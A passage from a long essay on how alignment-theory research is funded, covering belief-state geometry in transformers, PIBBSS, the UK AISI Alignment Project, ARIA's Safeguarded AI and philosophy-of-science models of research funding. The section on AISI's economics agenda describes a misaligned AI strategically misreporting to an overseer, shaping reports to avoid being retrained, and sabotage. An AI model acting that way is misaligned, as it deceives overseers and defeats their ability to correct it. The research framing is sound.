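| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then B | 36% | 59% | 5% |

Each row is a belief state. Its three probabilities add up to 1, so you can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. The points for all possible sequences can form a fractal. The theory predicts this shape from the machine's rules alone, before anyone trains a network.

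In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Riechers and three co-authors trained a small transformer to predict the output of a machine of this type, giving it only the letters. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers that represent the network's internal state at each step to the points in the triangle, and the map reproduced the fractal.

A second source tested whether the network tracked more than it needed to predict the next symbol. The source prints two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and starts again. An observer waiting for the first bit and one waiting for the second both expect 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they differ in what they expect after that. The network's internal states preserved such distinctions, spread over several layers.

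These are strong results because the researchers could have failed to find the predicted shape. But they had designed the sources and knew the hidden states in advance, and nobody has a comparable list for human language. A linear map also shows only that the information is present in the network. Researchers would need further experiments to show how the network uses it.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. Lightspeed Grants, a fund that aimed to decide quickly, paid for the early work, and Shai continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers was at MATS for part of the project. Gietelink Oldenziel, another author, was from Refine.

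### Which design produced lasting approaches

The histories of Timaeus and Simplex support the idea behind PIBBSS, that a field can get new formalisms by recruiting people who already know them. Murfet had published dozens of papers in algebraic geometry and related subjects, and Riechers had trained in computational mechanics. Neither could have acquired that knowledge in a three-month programme. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics also already had academic readers, as adapted formalisms usually do.

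PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit for Simplex and for bringing singular learning theory into alignment. It supported Simplex after another funder had paid for the start, and singular learning theory entered the field largely through Murfet's online seminars. MATS and Refine supplied people who helped both efforts. Gietelink Oldenziel's work at Timaeus followed Murfet's agenda and used Watanabe's mathematics, so it is hard to count as a late success for Refine.

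It is also too early to say whether either approach makes AI systems safer. Each has survived for several years and attracted funding, but a theory can do both without improving safety. Successes are easier to find than fellows who brought in a formalism and quietly gave it up, so two imported formalisms are a poor basis for estimating how often recruiting from other sciences works.

None of the programmes had a control group, and their effects are even harder to separate because some people moved between programmes. MATS could most easily form a control group, because it has had many more qualified applicants than places.

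## Government money sorted by academic discipline: the UK's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI

PIBBSS brought scientists into alignment research a few at a time. In July 2025 the British government set out to attract many more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems and funds research on their risks, opened the Alignment Project, a worldwide competition for grants of up to £1 million, with topics arranged by academic discipline. Another state body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had already begun funding new mathematics for describing AI systems and proving them safe. ARIA also helped fund the Alignment Project, but its own schemes funded theorists whom a call organised by discipline would probably miss.

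### A call addressed to specialists

A call for proposals can favour adapted formalisms before anyone has applied. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups alignment questions by discipline, ordered roughly from theory to experiment, and suggests that researchers go straight to their own field. The fields include complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and information theory. An economist will find problems stated in familiar terms, with references to papers she has probably read. Someone whose problem belongs to no discipline has no such list, and must first convince the assessors that the problem is real.

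AISI did not exclude such people, since it welcomed any project on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things or how to build systems that don't attempt them. It also warned applicants not to treat a list's length as a sign of importance, because the longer lists mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on.

The timetable also favoured recognisable problems. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applications closed on 10 September 2025 and AISI planned to announce the results of the first assessment a week later. Assessors sorting hundreds of proposals in a week have little time to learn an unfamiliar formalism. Shortlisted applicants would then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". This stage suited academics new to alignment, whom AISI particularly hoped to attract.

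Payment terms can also exclude people. AISI's *Grants* describes an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, which was open to academic institutions and non-profits. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after recipients had reported on agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but an independent theorist like Wentworth would need to find a host organisation first.

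None of this amounts to a bias against theory. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad". In statements published by AISI, two of the project's seven advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised it for seeking provable guarantees.

### Two alignment problems restated as economics

AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats deceptive AI as a problem of information design, the branch of economics that studies what an informed party will choose to reveal. It cites Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's (2011) model of persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for reporting what it knows, and a receiver who knows the rule decides what to do.

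Suppose an AI system checks 100 programs, of which 30 are safe, and a human overseer approves any program that is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. A system that maximizes approvals will report all 30 safe programs as safe, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of its "safe" reports are then true, which is just enough for the overseer to approve all 60. The overseer knows exactly how the system misleads and still approves 30 unsafe programs. If the overseer could commit to a threshold of 90 per cent, the system could get only about three unsafe programs approved along with the 30 safe ones.

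AISI asks whether people can get more information out of a misaligned system in ways like this, for instance by limiting the form its messages take. It also notes that the economics needs extending, because economists normally treat the sender's goals as fixed, while developers can change an AI system's goals by training it in response to what it does. A system that can predict this may choose its reports partly to avoid being changed.

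The second problem is that a future system may be able to do things its designers have not thought of. AISI restates this as robust mechanism design, which looks for rules that work even when the designer knows little about the other party. One of its starting points is a result by Gabriel Carroll (2015) about an employer who does not know everything a worker could do. Carroll proved that the employer gets the best guarantee by paying the worker a fixed share of the output.

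For example, the employer knows that the worker can produce £100 of output at a personal cost of £25, and offers the worker half the output. The worker can then be sure of a net gain of £50 − £25 = £25, and will choose another action only if its expected net gain is at least as large. The worker's half of the expected output must therefore be worth at least £25, and so must the employer's half, whichever action the worker chooses.

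The guarantee depends on output never falling below zero. Suppose the worker discovers a gamble that costs nothing and has a 60 per cent chance of producing £100 and a 40 per cent chance of destroying £1,000 of the employer's property. If pay cannot be negative, the worker expects to gain 0.6 × £50 = £30 from their share and takes the gamble, while the employer expects to lose £370. AISI does not want to assume that an AI system will never commit sabotage, so it asks what arrangement is best when the designer has to trade usefulness against the chance of serious harm. Translating the problem into economics keeps the hard part of alignment and shows that the theorem's assumption of non-negative output has to be dropped.

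Open-source game theory, another of the listed topics, is closer to MIRI's interests. It studies agents that can read some of each other's code, as functional decision theory often assumes. AISI recommends the open problems that Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and his co-authors collected in 2022. A question from MIRI's circle could therefore appear in the call once someone had restated it as game theory.

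### The first round

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded, a far smaller share than at the LTFF, but 59 per cent of shortlisted applications did. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had grown from £15 million at launch to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

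One award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. AISI's call had cited the two for a 2005 paper on robust mechanism design and a 2019 paper on information design, and their project applies both subjects to AI. They plan to model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They will also study "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers. This gives the designer of the rules a way to influence behaviour that isn't available with human negotiators, who can't be made to forget a conversation.

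This is pure adaptation, because Bergemann and Morris keep the mathematics they helped develop and extend it to agents with an unusual property. If they had no plans to study alignment before the call, the funding changed which problem they studied but not the formalism they used.

The following table classifies six awards by their public descriptions. An award counts as adapted if its description names mathematics or a method from an established discipline, and as invented if it proposes new definitions instead. Projects that mainly build or test systems form a separate class. A project is undetermined if its description proposes theoretical work without naming a formalism. The descriptions come from AISI, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and the ELLIS Institute (2026).

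| Recipients | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Adapted (economics) |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution | Adapted (physics) |
| Benjamin Van Roy, Stanford | A general model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Undetermined |
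| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, Stanford | The data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Undetermined |
| LawZero, a non-profit | An AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them, with as little agency as possible in the checker | Building |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Testing |

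None of the six projects clearly invents a formalism, and none belongs to agent foundations. Van Roy's comes closest to inventing one, since a general model of misalignment might require new definitions. But the six are a tenth of the awards, and AISI chose three of them to illustrate the portfolio's range, so agent foundations could still appear among the other 54. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four Canadian awards of up to $165,000 a year. Two went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. Amii (2026) describes their work as making AI systems more trustworthy and secure, which is too general to classify.

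The advisers' fields overlap with those of the awards. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is one of the advisers guiding the project's research focus. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board, separate from the advisory group, assess full proposals, but an applicant whose founder helps guide the fund is likely to understand its priorities.

AISI and the government both announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, without giving a reason. AISI did expect to run other academic grant schemes. The government had called the £27 million "available" in February, but AISI now says more than £27 million was awarded in the first round, which would leave little for a second unless the backers gave more.

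### ARIA orders a new language

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation* (2025) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI systems. People would write a mathematical model of part of the world and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as a limit on the probability of harm. AI would then find a controller for a system such as an electricity grid, and a proof that the controller met the specification in that model.

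The proof takes the form of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. Imagine a controller draining a tank that overflows at level 10. Each minute the level falls by one with probability 2/3 and rises by one with probability 1/3, and the process stops when the tank is empty. Give each level x a score of

V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

A fall halves the score and a rise doubles it, so on average each step multiplies the score by 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. The expected score never increases, and the score is 1 when the tank overflows, so the probability of an overflow cannot exceed the starting score. From level 3 this is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. Probability theorists call such a function a supermartingale. A small program can check the arithmetic regardless of who or what proposed the function, so an unreliable AI system could safely search for one. However, the guarantee applies to the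 real tank only to the extent that the model of it is accurate.

Real systems combine kinds of behaviour that engineers model in different languages. A power grid, for example, has switches that are on or off, currents that vary continuously, random demand and perhaps a neural network controlling it. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, that choosing any one modelling language would limit what the programme could cover. ARIA therefore commissioned a common language in which people and AI systems could write and combine all these kinds of model. The language must also handle cases where nobody can put a single probability on an event. Ammann's most ambitious comparison for the language is with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

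ARIA bet on category theory as the foundation. Category theory studies objects and the arrows between them, especially how arrows join end to end. Electronic circuits, computer programs and random processes can all be drawn as boxes connected by wires, and category theorists can state rules for joining the boxes that hold whatever the boxes contain. If the rules are right, engineers can prove something about each part of a system and combine the proofs, instead of writing a new proof for the whole system.

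ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory awards. Judging by their titles, nine use category theory or one of its standard constructions, and 11 come from logic, program verification and related parts of computer science. One applies computational mechanics, the theory that Simplex uses. The last is Vanessa Kosoy's, for learning-theoretic AI safety. People outside universities, including two independent researchers, lead six of the projects, so an academic job was not required.

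By the rule used for the Alignment Project, 21 of the 22 start from an established formalism, although ARIA wanted the group to produce something new. ARIA asked for a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, which is much closer to commissioning an invented formalism than anything in AISI's call. It also named the approach it expected to succeed, which the category theorists it funded were already using. The funding paid for their time and directed them towards a shared application, but there is no sign that it led anyone to take up category theory.

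The programme's basic set-up also leaves out the central question of agent foundations. A certificate covers a controller joined to a model of the world, so it assumes the separation between agent and environment that Demski and Garrabrant questioned. That assumption is reasonable for a power grid, but less so for a system that can model its own hardware or persuade the people who wrote the specification.

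### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had reserved £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, then cancelled the competition close to the deadline in 2025.

David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought most of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

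The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gives the same reason and a political one. ARIA had hoped that governments would agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and she now considers timely agreement less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's reasoning favoured theory because companies would improve their models with or without £18 million from the British government, but had no comparable reason to pay category theorists. The extra money still came with a change of purpose, as Dalrymple wanted faster results and suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools, including theory, and only the money for applications remained. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites proposals for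 security software, which teams develop in eight-week cycles while a central group of testers attacks it. The call may attract logicians who can verify encryption protocols, but it offers little to researchers who want to define agency.

### Invented theory through an open question

State money has nevertheless reached agent foundations through a smaller ARIA scheme with fewer categories. ARIA's *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call* covered one broad question, how mathematics could help ensure that powerful AI systems interact safely with the world, and offered up to £500,000 per project. Programme directors at ARIA can make such awards outside their main programmes. Dalrymple planned about ten awards, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15.

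At least two of these support agent foundations. One funds Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda at her own laboratory, so she has both a seed award and a place among the theory teams. Another went to Dovetail, a small research group whose topics include what kinds of world model an agent must contain. Daniel Murfet also received an award for work on singular learning theory at Timaeus.

Dovetail used its grant to advertise ten-week fellowships in 2026 for about four to six mathematicians, at £30 an hour. The work is purely mathematical and includes finding formal definitions for ideas that still lack them. ARIA's conditions required fellows to live in Britain and finish by mid-August. Dovetail warned applicants that newcomers need about six weeks to learn the basic concepts, and that large results usually take more than ten weeks. A newcomer could therefore expect perhaps a month of productive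 research before the funding ended.

Kosoy's two awards are good evidence that a government funder can support an invented formalism without making its author abandon it. They also show that such a formalism can become easier to fund when it fits an established subject. Infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty with sets of probabilities, which places it within imprecise probability, and ARIA was looking for experts in that field. Dovetail's research as a whole had no comparable label, and its funding came from the scheme that didn't require one.

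### Senior academics and problems without a discipline

The strongest reason to organise a call by discipline is the people it attracts. Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Duchi bring techniques that take years to learn, and they have students who can build theses on the new problems. Open Philanthropy hoped for the same benefit when it paid for Russell's centre at Berkeley. The four researchers' colleagues can also check the results, a kind of checking MIRI struggled to arrange for its own work.

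The gain could be temporary. An economist whose grant ends has plenty of other subjects to study, and AISI has not offered a second round to keep the first 60 groups interested. Some applicants may also have relabelled existing work as AI safety, which Open Philanthropy noticed some researchers appeared to do in the Future of Life Institute's competition. AISI's research sponsors may have reduced this risk by questioning applicants about how their projects would help. The best check will be to compare the winners' papers with what they published before 2025 and see which winners continue after their grants end.

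When a funding call is organized by discipline, the theorists it overlooks have few other sponsors. Soares and Fallenstein chose MIRI's topics partly because no academic community was working on them, so a list of academic communities was likely to fit those topics badly. Sometimes a problem can be restated for an existing discipline. Fallenstein and Kumar turned self-trusting programs into a question for specialists in automated proof, and researchers restated open-source game theory in a similar way. But this works only after someone has defined the problem well enough to translate it, and AISI's call had no heading for that earlier stage.

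AISI could have covered that stage cheaply. ARIA's 15 seed awards would have cost £7.5 million in total even if each had reached the £500,000 limit, and ARIA expected most to cost less. The difficulty is finding people to judge such proposals. Dalrymple knew the field and had the authority to choose, whereas a panel of economists and computer scientists would probably have had as much trouble with Dovetail's definitions as Open Philanthropy's reviewers had with MIRI's.

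## Models of how funding and credit divide researchers among approaches

A funder who wants to support both economists and groups like Dovetail has to decide how many of each to fund. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of this choice since 1990. They call the subject the division of cognitive labour, meaning how a research community divides its members among competing approaches. The models can show how a rule for sharing credit or money would affect a whole community if its members behaved in certain ways, but they offer no evidence about whether a grant changed a particular theorist's mind.

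### Ten theorists and two formalisms

Philip Kitcher began this line of work by observing that a scientific community may do worse if everyone joins the approach most likely to succeed than if a few people back a weaker one. Suppose ten theorists can each work on one of two formalisms. With n people, the first succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and the second, independently, with probability 0.2(1 − 0.7ⁿ). Each extra person helps less than the one before, and the chance of success stays below 50 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second.

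| Theorists on the first / second | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.486 | 0 | 0.486 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.480 | 0.060 | 0.511 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.471 | 0.102 | 0.525 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.459 | 0.131 | 0.530 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.441 | 0.152 | 0.526 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.513 |

Theorists who want to work on the formalism more likely to succeed will all choose the first. But the tenth theorist raises its chances by only 0.6 of a percentage point, and could instead give the second formalism a 6 per cent chance by working on it alone. The community does best with seven theorists on the first formalism and three on the second.

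The philosopher Shahar Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, credits Kitcher with showing that researchers who want credit can divide themselves among approaches better than researchers who want only truth. Suppose that each successful formalism brings one unit of credit, which everyone who worked on it shares equally. If nine theorists work on the first formalism and one on the second, each of the nine expects 0.480/9 = 0.053 units, and the one working alone expects 0.060. Nobody gains by moving, since a tenth person on the first would expect 0.049 and a second person on the second would expect 0.051. The desire for credit therefore leads one theorist to work on the neglected formalism, which raises the community's chance of success from 0.486 to 0.511.

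Credit doesn't move enough theorists to the second formalism. If eight work on the first and two on the second, each of the two expects 0.051 units of credit and could get 0.053 by switching, so the split returns to nine and one. Theorists compare their own shares of the credit, whereas a planner would compare what each theorist adds. A funder could make up the difference with a bonus, and three theorists would stay on the second formalism if success with it brought at least 35 per cent more credit than success with the first.

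### Credit for coming first, and limits on communication

In 2003 Michael Strevens analysed the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He defended it by arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little or nothing for society. Within one formalism, the rule need not change anyone's behaviour. If all nine theorists are equally likely to finish first, a one-in-nine chance of all the credit has the same expected value as a guaranteed ninth of it, though a cautious person would prefer the guaranteed share.

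The priority rule matters more when two formalisms would answer the same question. Suppose each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. The lone theorist on the second formalism then expects 0.06 × (1 − 0.48/2) = 0.046 units, which is less than the 0.049 available from joining the others. All ten end up on the first formalism, and the community's chances fall back to 0.486. With these numbers, the rule worsens the balance between exploring new approaches and exploiting known ones, although Avin lists it among the devices modellers have recommended for improving that balance. The problem disappears if the formalisms answer different questions, as in the case of researchers working on logical induction and those inferring rewards from behaviour, who were not racing each other.

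Kevin Zollman asked in 2010 whether scientists should always see one another's results. In his models, researchers repeatedly choose between two methods and revise their opinions of each as results come in. For example, a new method might work 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. The new method has a 6.4 per cent chance (0.4³) of failing in its first three trials. If everyone sees the failures and gives up on it, nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If two groups try the method separately, the chance that both start with three failures is only 0.4 per cent.

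Zollman's remedy of limiting communication also slows the spread of good results. MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its results private only partly resembles this remedy, because isolated groups help the community only if they eventually report what they found.

### A landscape of projects

Kitcher, Strevens and Zollman all assumed that scientists decide for themselves what to study. Avin pointed out that many projects go ahead only if a funding body selects them, and he built a simulation that includes a funder. He started from a model that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009, in which scientists explore a landscape divided into a grid. Each square is a possible project, nearby squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the importance of what the project would discover. Weisberg and Muldoon compared followers, who preferred squares that others had explored, with mavericks,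 who avoided them. All the scientists in Avin's version behave alike, so any difference between runs comes from the funder.

A scientist in the simulation works on one square for two to seven years. When the grant ends, the simulation adds the finished project's importance to the field's total, and the scientist applies to move to the highest adjoining square. Newcomers apply from random squares. Roughly one candidate in five wins a grant, and the rest leave the field. Each run covers 50 years.

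The landscape also changes as people work on it. A finished project loses all its remaining value, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects, which are now less novel, and it creates a new hill somewhere else at random, as one breakthrough can open up a distant subject. Avin compared five rules for choosing among candidates:

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
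|---|---|
| Ideal selection | The candidates with the most valuable projects, whether or not anyone could know it |
| Peer review | The candidates with the most valuable projects among those close to earlier work |
| Past funding | Only the scientists who had grants at the start |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random |
| Triage | Half by peer review, half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge |

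Ideal selection is a benchmark that no real funder could carry out. The simulated peer reviewers judge every project within two squares of earlier work perfectly, which real reviewers do not, but they cannot judge anything further away. Avin based this limit partly on research by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that grant proposals scored best when about half their key terms were new to the literature, and that scores dropped sharply once more than 70 per cent were new. He estimated that a project one square away shares 50 to 70 per cent of its content with its neighbour, and that a project three squares away shares too little to survive peer review.

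### Six experiments

In the first experiment, finished projects lost their value but the landscape did not otherwise change. Ideal selection did best, by margins that varied with the size of the landscape. The second experiment added the other two kinds of change, and the lottery then did about as well as ideal selection on large landscapes. So did triage, which Avin introduced in the third experiment.

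The choice of rule had a significant effect on grids of 100 × 100 squares and above, but mattered much less on small grids. In an earlier draft, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the lottery did slightly worse than both peer review and past funding on a grid of 50 × 50, because it ignored useful information about earlier successes. On a grid of 500 × 500, the lottery did far better than either.

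The fourth experiment varied how far reviewers could see on a 150 × 150 grid. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares. Peer review did better when they could see farther, but triage still beat it at four or five squares.

In the last two experiments, Avin examined two reasons a funder might still prefer peer review. First, a government agency may need to show that most of its grants produced something. Peer review guaranteed a better minimum result when only finished projects changed, but this advantage largely disappeared when the whole landscape was changing. Second, funders may like to renew grants because past recipients have a record that is easy to defend. Over the 50 years, peer review and past funding renewed many grants and produced less than the lottery, triage and ideal selection, which renewed few.

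Lotteries did well because reviewers who can judge only familiar projects keep funding work on hills the field has already found. Each discovery there leaves less to find, while new hills appear where no reviewer can see them. A lottery wastes some grants on worthless squares, but it sometimes funds a newcomer on an undiscovered hill, whose work then makes the area visible to everyone else.

Avin argues that explorers matter more when the landscape is large relative to the community. This can't fully explain his results, because he kept the ratio fixed at one scientist for every 200 squares. Larger grids also produce larger totals and reduce the effect of luck, so an advantage that existed at every size would have been easier to detect on them. In the main comparisons he averaged five runs for each rule, so chance could still have affected the results somewhat.

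A 100 × 100 grid represents 10,000 distinct proposals on one topic. Avin thinks this is too many for a narrow speciality and, if anything, too few for a subject as broad as new cancer therapies. By the same reasoning, a fund limited to extensions of causal influence diagrams could rely on expert reviewers, while a fund for work on how mathematics might make AI safe, such as ARIA's, has more to gain from choosing some grantees at random.

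### Lotteries or a little for everyone

Some funders already award grants partly by lottery. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three such programmes for unusual ideas, two in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. The oldest, run by the Health Research Council of New Zealand, dates from 2013. Krakovna proposed a similar lottery among alignment projects that had passed a quality filter.

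Chance already plays a part in ordinary peer review. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) cites an analysis in which statisticians resampled reviewers' scores from an Australian medical research council to create 1,000 imaginary panels. Only 255 of the 620 funded proposals would have won grants under every panel.

Sakamoto nevertheless objected that the simulation left out the most familiar alternative to competition, which is to give every researcher a modest sum, as universities have long done with block grants. He also doubted two assumptions that favoured the lottery. Simulated scientists leave the field after one failed application, and their replacements start in random places, whereas real newcomers mostly come from existing research groups and begin near their teachers.

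Sakamoto therefore built a model in which 20 scientists on a 101 × 101 grid share 50 units of money each round. Some of the money goes to the five who achieved most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or equally to all 20. Scientists leave only after two rounds in a row without doing research. A setting he calls openness determines the probability that a replacement comes from another discipline and starts at a random place on the grid.

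Equal shares keep unfashionable researchers going for longer. Take a scientist who is far from any known hill and never wins competitive money. If α is the probability that this person does no research in a given round, the expected stay in the field is

(1 + α)/α² rounds

Suppose 20 of the 50 units are not competitive. Under the lottery, the scientist has a one-in-four chance of receiving four units, α is about 0.75, and the expected stay is three rounds. With equal shares, everyone gets one unit, α is about 0.37, and the expected stay is ten rounds. The extra time may be enough to cross a valley and reach a new hill.

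The results depended on how many newcomers came from other disciplines. When all of them did, lotteries and equal shares did about equally well, and the best policy was to award 60 to 80 per cent of the money by competition. When every newcomer came from within the discipline, awarding all the money by competition was better than awarding any of it by lottery, and equal shares did much better than lotteries. In between, equal shares were clearly better than lotteries if fewer than a fifth of newcomers were outsiders, and lotteries were slightly better otherwise.

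Newcomers enter alignment theory as apprentices through MATS and as outsiders through PIBBSS and AISI. Sakamoto's results imply that the more a field relies on apprenticeship, the more it needs steady support for researchers working outside the popular topics.

This kind of steady support would be hard to provide outside universities. In the model, the amount of research is proportional to the money provided, but Sakamoto acknowledges that a very small grant might pay for no research at all. A salaried professor can use a small grant to continue an odd project, while an independent theorist offered a third of a living wage may have to take another job.

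### Paying for effort and paying for risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, asked why scientists avoid risky projects even though discoveries bring large rewards. They adapted an economic model of contracts in which an employer can see what a worker produces but not how hard the worker tried. In their version, the employer is the scientific community, which awards jobs, grants and prestige. It judges scientists by their publications and cannot see how many hours they worked or what they tried that failed.

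Suppose hard work lowers a researcher's satisfaction by 9 points, and anyone who does no work always fails. On a safe project that succeeds nine times in ten, success must feel at least 10 points better than failure to make the work worthwhile, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. On a risky project that succeeds three times in ten, the gap must be at least 30 points. The risky project may still be better for science. If its success is worth four times as much as the safe project's, it yields 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of value on average, against 0.9 for the safe one.

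The community could protect researchers who take risks by rewarding failures too, but some failures come from laziness, and rewarding those would weaken everyone's incentive to work. It could instead offer very large rewards for great discoveries. Gross and Bergstrom found that this would lead researchers to take more risks and would speed up science, but would leave the researchers worse off, because most of those who worked hard on risky projects would fail and receive little reward. Scientists largely set their own rules for hiring and prestige, so they settle for milder rewards and safer projects, even if they have no prejudice against new ideas.

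The model leaves out differences in talent, and its researchers attempt only one project each, so they cannot offset a risky study with a safe one. Evidence from published papers fits the model's general conclusion. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports that scientists avoid most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, though they take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. The most cited papers used novel strategies more often than the rest, and so did papers by people who had won any of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. But prizewinners are the people whose risks succeeded, so the comparison cannot show that a typical scientist would benefit from taking more risks.

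### What students can inherit

In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) models how a field can become more cautious even if nobody changes strategy, provided that cautious researchers train more of the next generation. The model leaves out individual choice. She simulated 100 laboratories, roughly half of them conservative and half risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. A risk-taking one earns between 2 and 20 units per success but succeeds much less often, and many never succeed. In each round an old laboratory closes, and a student from a laboratory with a lot of credit opens a new one of the same type as the one they trained in.

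Risk-taking spread more easily than its average rewards would suggest. In one set of simulations, where successes were worth 10 units, risky laboratories averaged 0.5 units a round and conservative ones 0.8, yet the two types took over the field equally often. This happened because the most successful risky laboratories could average 1.8 units, and only the laboratories at the top trained many successors. O'Connor found that fiercer competition favoured risk-taking for the same reason, although other philosophers had expected the opposite. She cautioned that young researchers who must publish quickly to get a job may still respond to competition by playing safe, an effect not included in her model.

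The result changed when success was hard to pass on, and conservative science tended to dominate. In these simulations, the student of a successful risk-taker also took risks but drew a fresh probability of success, which was usually low. O'Connor's example is that an economist who models household bargaining can teach a bright student to do the same, whereas a student of Einstein could not count on repeating his successes.

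A doctoral student at Berkeley can extend an adviser's work on assistance games and expect a result. Students can also learn an invented formalism once someone has written it down, as newcomers to infra-Bayesianism have done. The ability to invent a new formalism is much harder to teach, and Shimi's attempt to cultivate it at Refine fell short by his own account.

O'Connor uses the model to show how a field could become conservative, but does not claim that any field did so in this way. The model also fits university laboratories better than independent theorists, who seldom train many students.

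### Whether existential risk needs bolder science

Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* draws on several of these models to argue that ordinary scientific careers prepare people badly for studying threats to human survival. He distinguishes cold searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what a researcher already believes, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. For example, someone who sees the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 and tries 9 is doing a cold search. Currie calls a community creative if its members together are likely to explore a wide range of solutions.

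Following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, Currie blames several developments for making science colder. Scientists became professionals who depend on their peers' approval. Funders began to choose among detailed proposals on the advice of those peers. Laboratories grew so large that one bold decision could endanger the careers of everyone in them. Currie adds that only 3–4% of British doctoral students get a permanent university post, so young scientists have good reason to avoid unnecessary risks.

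Currie's objection to cold searches is specific to existential risk, including the risk from AI, which he considers an unusual subject. The events are unprecedented, so researchers have no past cases from which to build a theory. They involve complicated systems whose parts are hard to study separately. Researchers do not even know which dangers to count as existential risks. Currie compares this with palaeontology, where scientists with little evidence have done well by speculating freely and borrowing methods from many fields. He calls a science well adapted if its incentives encourage the kind of work its problems require, and argues that science as it stands is badly adapted to studying existential risk.

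A community can be creative in this sense even if its members are not, because cautious researchers who start from very different approaches will together explore a wide range of them. AISI's call to separate disciplines did something similar, though it left out approaches where no discipline has researchers.

Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, used remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli to question how widely Currie's account applies. Rovelli had complained that theoretical physicists speculate too freely and learn too little from the theories that already work. If he is right, a field can make plenty of guesses far from established theories and still be in poor health. Schneider concluded that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. Currie partly concedes the problem, admitting that his definition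 does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Schneider's objection does not undermine Currie's more modest point that incentives should suit the problem.

Several of these philosophers had ties to the field they were advising. Currie and Avin both worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also paid for the workshop that led to O'Connor's paper. All three published in *Creativity in Science*, a special issue of Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science. They may have been more open than most to arguments for unconventional research, although O'Connor's finding about competition contradicted a standard complaint about modern science.

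### A small field with few funders and no agreed score

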